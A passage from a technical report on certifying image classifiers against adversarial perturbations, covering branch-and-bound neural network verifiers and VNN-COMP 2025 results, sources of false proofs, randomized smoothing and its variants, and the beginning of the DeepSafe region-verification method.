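Some researchers try to close this gap with a tighter relaxation. A semidefinite relaxation also represents products of pairs of variables, so it captures more of how units depend on each other. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) adds the constraint that these products can't be negative. Its bounds were consistently tighter than standard semidefinite ones and often matched the exact minimum. However, the optimisation problem becomes much larger, and the fastest general verifiers still combine simpler linear bounds with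 splitting.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into smaller cases and computes a new lower bound for each. It drops every case whose bound is above zero and splits the others again. It stops when no case is left, which proves the property, or when it finds a real counterexample.

Splitting the example at s = 0 settles it. For s ≤ 0, the first unit is off. The second unit's input is at most −1, so that unit is off too, and the margin is exactly 0.4. For s ≥ 0, the first unit returns s, and the second unit's input now ranges from −1 to 1 instead of −3 to 1. Its upper line becomes s/2, so

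f ≥ s − s/2 + 0.4 = s/2 + 0.4 ≥ 0.4.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.6 | no |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | −1.6 | no |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | −0.6 | no |
| Linear relaxation, best slope (¼) | −0.1 | no |
| Split at s = 0 | 0.4 | yes |

The last inequality hides a practical difficulty. CROWN's final step minimises over the whole box of pixel changes, which still contains points with s = −2. There, s/2 + 0.4 is −0.6, and the proof would fail. β-CROWN brings the split constraint back in with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since s is at least 0 in this case, subtracting βs can only lower the right-hand side, so

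f ≥ s/2 + 0.4 − βs

is also valid. With β = ½ the terms in s cancel, and the bound is 0.4 over the whole box. β-CROWN finds the multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does for the slopes. This keeps every step a simple bound propagation, so a graphics processor can work on large numbers of cases in parallel without solving a linear program for each.

If the verifier had kept the second unit's old range of −3 to 1 instead of recomputing it, the best bound in both halves would still have been −0.1, and the verifier would have had to split the second unit as well. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, tightens such ranges after each split. The team says that in one application to control systems it reduced the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

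Verifiers can split the range of a pixel instead of the state of a unit. This works well with only a few inputs, and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does so on smaller problems. With 3,072 inputs, halving the range of one pixel barely improves the bounds, so verifiers for image classifiers mostly split units. The order of the splits also matters, because splitting a poorly chosen unit doubles the number of cases without improving the bounds much, and twenty splits along every path make about a million cases.

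NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, reduces the number of cases by learning from failures. In the example, it could record that the first unit can't be off while the second is on, then skip that combination wherever it comes up again. Charon, from Anderson's team, combines splitting with an attack on each region. Smaller regions have tighter bounds and make it easier for a gradient search to find a counterexample. In the team's 2019 tests, Charon solved 16.6 times as many problems as Reluplex.

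### How far verifiers get in competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, each a set of related problems. Teams chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. A correct proof or counterexample scored 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark had 100.

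α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won the regular track with 1,566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, note that α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to be converging on the same design, linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside branch and bound.

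*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next results for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes that edition, which again used standard file formats, common hardware and settings chosen by the tools' developers. The detailed figures here are for 2025.

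Three of the 2025 benchmarks test image classifiers with ordinary modern designs. Each has 200 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks, a common convolutional design, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The third benchmark uses small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images. These networks divide each image into patches and compute how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one.

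| Benchmark | Weights per network | α,β-CROWN: proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% |

NeuralSAT solved 56.0%, 76.5% and 33.5% of these benchmarks, and PyRAT solved 43.0%, 51.5% and 41.5%. The budget for the vision transformers was 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues refer to the report on the 2022 competition for the budgets on the other two benchmarks.

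The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about fifty times smaller than the TinyImageNet network, but α,β-CROWN left three times as many of their problems undecided. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the pixels and pass them through a softmax, which is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. But α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. Those problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values, so some were far narrower than a usual robustness test.

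These shares are not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed all three benchmarks, removed the images that basic CROWN could prove robust, because they would not show differences between the tools. For the vision transformers, it also removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial example in 100 steps with 1,000 restarts. The other two benchmarks include some images that have adversarial examples, and a tool solves such an image by finding an adversarial example.

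For example, suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 250 of these, and basic CROWN proves another 300 robust. The remaining 250 go to branch and bound, which proves 150 robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 80. Branch and bound has solved 170 of the 250 hard problems, or 68%, but certified accuracy is only (300 + 150)/1,000 = 45%. The true robust accuracy is between 45% and 53%, depending on how many of the 80 undecided images are robust.

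Filtering can therefore make a verifier look better or worse than it would on the full test set, depending on how many easy images the developers removed and whether those were easy to prove or easy to break. The shares are useful for comparing tools on identical problems, though this comparison may favour a verifier whose team built the networks and selected the images.

### How a "proof" can be wrong

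A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. An error in a bound may go unnoticed for a long time, because running the network once can confirm a counterexample but not a proof.

If tools in the competition disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it works and penalise the tool that claimed a proof. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points. With a penalty of 150 points, guessing lowers a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right less than 93.75% of the time and other tools catch its mistakes.

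SoundnessBench tests for such mistakes with 50 problems, each with a counterexample hidden where PGD is unlikely to find it, so any claimed proof is false. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed proofs for 12 other problems, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, found none and claimed 18 proofs. NeuralSAT and CORA had answered all 100 of Manino's logic puzzles correctly, so one set of problems with known answers isn't enough to establish soundness. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' failures because its own team built SoundnessBench.

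Some tools don't attempt a full proof on every problem. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs and improves on them with a local search, then reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, it reported 816 proofs, of which 403 were wrong when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. Its developer accurately describes the answers as high-confidence but unsound.

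Rounding is a subtler source of error. Verifiers usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of terms, and different processors may add them in different orders, so their results may differ.

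This can invalidate a proof because the verifier's bounds may be slightly too high, or because the network in use may compute slightly different logits from those in the proof. Both errors matter only when the margin is tiny, but an attacker can search for images with tiny margins. Le and Cao cite Jia and Rinard (2021), who developed an efficient search for counterexamples to false robustness claims and constructed networks that exploit weaknesses in verifiers. Le and Cao also report that 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong in a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues aimed at floating-point errors.

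In the 2025 competition, the organisers ran into the same problem. They found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another, so they scored the results twice. The first scoring required a counterexample to work exactly on their own machines, while the second accepted one that missed by up to a millionth.

The choice of scoring moved NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, from first place to last on CIFAR-100. The first scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs out of 200 problems and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. These can't all be right, since they add up to more than 200. The second scoring rejected 19 of NNV's proofs. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs. The first scoring also gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for their false proofs on SoundnessBench, while the second penalised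 them. The top four places overall were the same under both scorings.

The rule that looked stricter was thus more lenient towards false proofs. The tolerance also has a drawback, because a robust network whose smallest margin is half a millionth could still count as broken. A developer can avoid both problems by asking the verifier to prove a margin well above any plausible rounding error, for instance above 0.001 instead of 0.

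The verifier can also guard against rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it keeps its bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic, which usually means rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the small network, the proof would list the split at s = 0, the lines used in each half and the multiplier β = ½. The checker would only have to confirm a few inequalities and verify that the two halves cover every case. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

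### What to do with a timeout

If the verifier times out on an image, that image counts as neither certified nor broken. A useful report therefore gives the number of images proved robust, the number broken and the number undecided, along with the time limit and the hardware.

Running a verifier for longer on the same machine often helps little. Le and Cao conclude from the 2025 competition's results that α,β-CROWN needs no more than five minutes for the vast majority of the problems it can solve. A tester can instead run a stronger attack on the undecided images or try a different verifier. NeuralSAT solved more problems than PyRAT on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but fewer on the vision transformers, so the best second tool depends on the network.

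A verifier can also time out because of how a network is written. Another 2025 benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function, and are therefore exactly as robust, but are harder to verify. For example, a unit that is always on passes its input t along unchanged, and one could replace it with ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t) + c, which also equals t. If c lies inside the range of t, the verifier must then handle two unstable units instead of none. α,β-CROWN solved only 77.7% of the benchmark's problems.

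If an image remains undecided at the required ε, the tester can look for the largest ε at which a proof succeeds. Proofs are often much easier at a smaller ε. For the small network, halving ε made interval bounds sufficient. The tester should then report the smaller ε with the result, because a proof at 1/255 does not cover changes of 2/255.

The share of images proved robust can fall steeply as ε grows. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images per network. Averaged over the networks, it proved robustness for 81.6% of the images at ε = 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. Each increase of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. These budgets are far below the usual 0.3 for MNIST, presumably because the networks were trained without any defence.

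The differences between seeds were just as large. At 0.007, the standard deviation across the ten networks was 28.9 percentage points, although the standard deviation of their clean accuracies was only 0.057 points. A proof therefore applies to only one set of weights, and a retrained network has to be verified again.

Le and Cao also compare this spread with eleven papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. The comparison is suggestive, but it probably overstates the problem for networks trained for certification, which may vary much less between seeds. Their figures also count only completed proofs, so they can't distinguish less robust networks from those that are merely harder to verify. Running AutoAttack on the same ten networks would help tell them apart.

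## Certifying large networks by adding random noise

A verifier has to bound every layer of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier from the original network and certifies that classifier instead, because it is easier to reason about. The method needs only the network's output labels, so it works with networks of any design and size. However, it runs the network thousands of times per image, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

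### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an image x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy result:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, or about 127 grey levels, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, while the certified distances are mostly below 2. A small shift of x therefore barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The share of the cloud that f assigns to each class can change only gradually, even if the output of f changes abruptly.

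Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a guarantee, and Li and colleagues (2018) improved the bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. If f gives the noisy copies of x the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

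R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in ℓ2 distance. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. R is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.53. Testers usually estimate only p_A. The other classes share the remaining probability, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to

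R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This gives 0.42 in the example, which is smaller but still correct.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ. The tester knows that f returns class A with probability p_A under noise centred at x, but doesn't know which noisy images f assigns to A. The proof therefore covers the worst case, where those images form the set that has probability p_A around x but the least possible probability around x + δ.

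For any noisy image z, the density around x + δ divided by the density around x is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. To build the worst set, we add images in order of increasing ratio, starting with those farthest in the direction opposite δ, until their total probability around x reaches p_A. The resulting set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The same reasoning is used in the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best test between two hypotheses.

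Only one dimension now matters. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the attacker moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖₂ towards it. Class A then keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 away. After a shift of 0.5, class A still has at least 61% of the probability, but after a shift of 0.7 it may have only 45%.

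R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the base classifier f could be a half-space whose label changes just beyond R. The certificate is exact for a linear classifier. In the CIFAR-sized linear example from the start of the report, the boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 0.90 away. Noise with σ = 0.5 leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.964, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.964) = 0.90, which matches that distance.

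### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, with a failure probability of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

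The two samples must be separate. If the tester picked the winner and measured its share on the same votes, the estimate would tend to be too high.

With σ = 0.5, the counts translate as follows:

| Votes out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,300 | 0.498 | abstain |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

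The last row, 1.91, is the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify, even if f returned the same class for every possible image and g could therefore never change its label. This limit rises slowly with more samples. A unanimous vote certifies 1.23 with 1,000 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 2.17 with a million.

Because of this limit, 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius of 2.0 at σ = 0.5. The original paper's summary of ImageNet results nevertheless lists 19% certified accuracy for that radius and noise level. The figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

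On a single graphics card from 2018, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours at that speed, and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images about 64 days. Cohen's team therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way.

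### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f, so it gives no guarantee if a developer deploys f without noise. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At a failure probability of 0.001 per image, a run over 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Unlike the broken defences that relied on randomness, smoothing has a proof that covers every attack within the radius. The proof holds even if the attacker knows f, σ and the whole procedure, provided that the defender draws new noise after receiving the image.

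A deployed system can make each prediction with far fewer than 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues use a statistical test that returns the leading class only if it is clearly ahead, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The test abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Abstention is also a weakness. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to make the top two classes almost equally probable, so the system abstains on most attempts. The certificate rules out a wrong label but doesn't guarantee an answer. A system that has to keep working under attack would need a smaller radius, within which the top class stays clearly more probable than the second.

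### Choosing the noise and training for it

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Suppose f labels noisy copies of an image correctly with probability 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and 0.6 at σ = 1. The radii are then 0.58, 0.64 and 0.25, so σ = 0.5 is best for this image, though a different value may well be best for another.

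On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers by Cohen's team were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The σ = 0.25 classifier had the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (49%), the σ = 0.5 classifier at radius 1.0 (37%), and the σ = 1 classifier at radius 3.0 (12%).

A larger image stays recognisable at noise levels that would obscure a smaller one, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise. For example, shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, from σ = 0.5 to 0.125.

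The base network must also learn to classify noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained with and without noise, using standard smoothing at σ = 0.5. They report certified accuracy at radius 0, which is the share of images labeled correctly without abstention. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.4% for a network trained on clean images and 63.4% for one trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

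Later methods train the network more directly for the majority vote. Salman and colleagues (2019) attack the smoothed classifier during training and add the resulting images to the training data. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues (2020), increases the certified radius directly, without using attacks. Jeong and Shin (2020) penalise the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. Developers can also combine several networks into one base classifier. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, an ensemble raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.4% to 48.4%.

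### The problem with ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ budget of r lets the attacker change all d pixel values by r at once, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this conversion for Gaussian noise.

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, so √d ≈ 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1.15 then guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.75/255 per value, which is less than one grey level. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires a unanimous vote and σ of at least 1.6, which is more than one and a half times the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, where images are smaller, the same radius of 1.15 guarantees 5.3/255.

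Cohen and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise, if only the class probabilities are known, one can certify exactly the changes inside the ℓ2 ball. No conversion to ℓ∞ can therefore certify a box larger than the one inscribed in this ball, because its corners would lie outside the ball.

They hoped that other noise distributions would suit other norms. One distribution in the table by Hong and colleagues gives an ℓ∞ radius of λ log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), where λ sets the scale of the noise. This formula doesn't include the number of pixel values, d, but the typical change to each value does depend on it, at about dλ/√3. To keep this change at 0.5 on the 224 × 224 image, λ has to be about 0.000006. With p_A = 0.989, the guaranteed radius is then below 0.006/255, more than a hundred times smaller than with Gaussian noise.

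Blum and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise that gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of ε for every base classifier must change nearly all pixel values by an amount that grows in proportion to ε√d. As images get larger, this noise eventually obscures their content. The result applies to certificates that treat f as a black box, so it doesn't rule out deterministic verification, which uses the network's weights.

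### Denoising the copies first

Training a large network on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and the noise lowers its accuracy. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a separate denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) then used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they are already trained for this task, and one denoising step per noisy copy is enough.

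The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier f, and the theorem holds for any f. If the denoiser distorts the picture, the votes may spread across more classes and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid. Diffusion-based purification has no such proof, so its robustness has to be judged from attack results.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev re-ran this design with 10,000 noisy copies per image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. Cohen's team had reached 49% and 37% in 2019, using the best σ for each radius.

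However, results depend heavily on the setup. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also combined a diffusion model with a large BEiT classifier, a type of vision transformer, at σ = 0.5 and with 10,000 copies. They measured 51.6% at radius 0.5, nearly 13 points less. A difference of a few points between smoothing results from different papers therefore means little unless the networks, test images and sample sizes match.

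Smoothing still compares well with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% certified accuracy for a smoothed ResNet-50 using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The best deterministic result they list is 41.2%, for LipNeXt, a network with two billion weights whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its guarantee has no failure probability.

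### Noise chosen for each image

The best σ differs between images, but choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate. The proof compares the same noise distribution centred on the original image and on the perturbed one, so it doesn't apply if a small change to the pixels also changes σ.

Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well as the label. One smoothed network picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a second smoothed network uses that σ to classify the image. If the choice of σ is certified within a radius of 0.8 and the label within 1.1, the whole system has a certified radius of 0.8. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability, so the total stays at 0.001. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

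The tables below compare this method with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin (2024) that tries several noise levels in turn. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent, and the column headings are ℓ2 radii.

| ImageNet | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
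| Multiscale | varies | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | varies | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

| CIFAR-10 | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
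| Multiscale | varies | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | varies | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. With 10,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.80 at σ = 0.25 or above 1.60 at σ = 0.5, however robust the classifier is.

Sun's team reports that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, relative gains that each equal about 6 percentage points. Its results against fixed noise are weaker. At every ImageNet radius in the table, one of the two fixed settings beats dual smoothing, and on CIFAR-10 dual smoothing leads only at the two largest radii, even though its classifier had extra training for the task and the fixed-noise one did not. The best fixed σ is therefore the better choice for meeting a single stated radius, while dual smoothing is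 useful if one system has to do reasonably well at both small and large radii.

Noise can also differ between pixels. Hong and colleagues show that if value i gets noise of size σᵢ, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with stronger noise. An ordinary ℓ2 guarantee covers a ball that must fit inside this ellipsoid, so the smallest σᵢ determines the ball's radius.

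### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers on smoothing summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. This average can be high even for a useless classifier. One that always answers "cat" labels 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and every vote is unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 5, each correctly labelled image gets a certified radius of 19, so the average is 1.9. A larger σ would raise the average further.

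The average also gives more weight to progress on images that are already easy. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, whereas raising it from 0.4 to 0.6, which may turn a failure into a certified success, adds only 0.25σ. Training can therefore improve the average while neglecting difficult images. Sun, Mao and colleagues make this objection in a separate paper on the metric. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as in the tables above, avoids both problems.

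### Discarding unclear copies

A developer might want to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify a false radius. If the filter discards 90% of the copies and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, that class appears to have a 90% share. But the proof applies to its share of all copies, which is only 9%. A small shift of the image can change which copies the filter keeps.

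Their simplest example is an image with a single pixel value of −0.1 and noise with σ = 1. The filter discards noisy values between −1 and 1. Values below −1 get label 0, and values above 1 get label 1. Label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

Keeping the discarded copies in the total fixes the mistake. The probabilities are then Φ(−0.9) ≈ 0.184 for label 0 and Φ(−1.1) ≈ 0.136 for label 1, and the two-class formula gives ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which is exactly right. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii of a published system with a confidence filter, so the mistake occurs in practice.

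### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

Voráček (2024) makes certification faster without weakening the guarantee. It uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the running count, so sampling can stop early. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with certified accuracies within about a percentage point of the standard procedure's.

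Lin's team goes further and replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. Their method runs the network once and approximates it near the image with a linear function, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the logits. It converts this normal distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from the result. The method took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and cut the time on ImageNet from 123.5 seconds to 10.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it cut the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

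Lin and colleagues claim that this preserves the formal guarantee, but their confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the error of the approximations used to derive that distribution. They bound part of that error, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and isn't used to compute the certified radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

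Their results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, sampling the smoothed classifier directly gives 8.4% certified accuracy at radius 0, while the new method gives 85.4%. The two figures can't both describe the same smoothed classifier, and only direct sampling follows the definition. The higher figure is better read as an estimate about the approximation than as a certified accuracy.

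Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ProxC, gives a weaker guarantee than standard smoothing, which gives one for each image separately. ProxC's guarantee holds only on average over many future images. By default, at most 5% of those images will be ones that ProxC approves even though an attacker has changed the label.

ProxC first runs the standard certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It then sets a threshold for the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of an image, high enough that few images without a certificate pass. A new image needs 50 runs of the network to determine its label and one more to check its confidence against the threshold, compared with 2,000 runs for the standard certificate.

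| ImageNet, ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | Radius | Images approved | Approved and correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| ProxC | 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| Standard smoothing | 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| ProxC | 0.5 | 29.0% | 28.0% |

The 5% is a share of all images, not just the approved ones. If ProxC approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. These may also be concentrated in one class or one kind of picture, because the guarantee doesn't cover subgroups. The guarantee also assumes that the original images, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A new camera or a change of season could break that assumption, whereas a standard certificate would still hold for each image it covers.

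ProxC also needs more calibration images at larger radii. To allow for an attack of size r, it lowers the permitted failure rate on those images from 5% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The statistical correction always counts one extra failure, so with 500 calibration images ProxC can't establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. At radius 0.75, it would need about 1,200 images before it could approve anything. A version that samples more heavily during calibration eases this limit.

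ProxC can also serve as a filter, so that only the images it rejects go through the standard certificate. At radius 0.14, this takes an average of 829 runs per image, 2.4 times fewer than usual, and approves 72.4% of images. The standard certificate alone approves fewer, because ProxC approves some images without proof. Zargarbashi's team suggests ProxC for tasks such as auditing large datasets, where an occasional false approval is acceptable. A decision that depends on a single image still requires the standard certificate.

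## DeepSafe: verifying regions found in the data

A robustness proof for a test image covers only the surroundings of that image. A developer could verify every CIFAR-10 test image at 8/255 and still have no guarantee for a new photograph, which will almost certainly differ from all of them by more than that. One might instead require that any two inputs close to each other get the same label:

for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ < ε, then F(x) = F(x′),

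where F(x) is the network's label for x. No useful classifier satisfies this rule. If a picture of a cat gradually blends into a picture of a dog, the label has to change somewhere along the way, and the blends just before and just after that point can be as close together as one likes.

As a compromise, *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used labelled data to find regions where the label should stay the same, then used a verifier to check whether it does. An earlier refinement of the global rule compared confidence scores instead of labels, but still required someone to find suitable regions by hand.

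### From labelled data to regions

DeepSafe finds its regions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts from k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so Gopinath's team ran it in a loop:

1. Run k-means on all labelled inputs, with k equal to the number of labels.
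2. If a cluster contains more than one label, run k-means again on that cluster alone, with k equal to the number of labels in it.
3. Repeat step 2 until every cluster has a single label.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with label A at 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, and label B at 4 and 5. The first clustering run separates {9, 10, 11} from the rest. The other cluster contains both labels, so a second run splits it into {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5}. Label A now has two regions. Similarly, two ways of writing a 7 could each get their own region.

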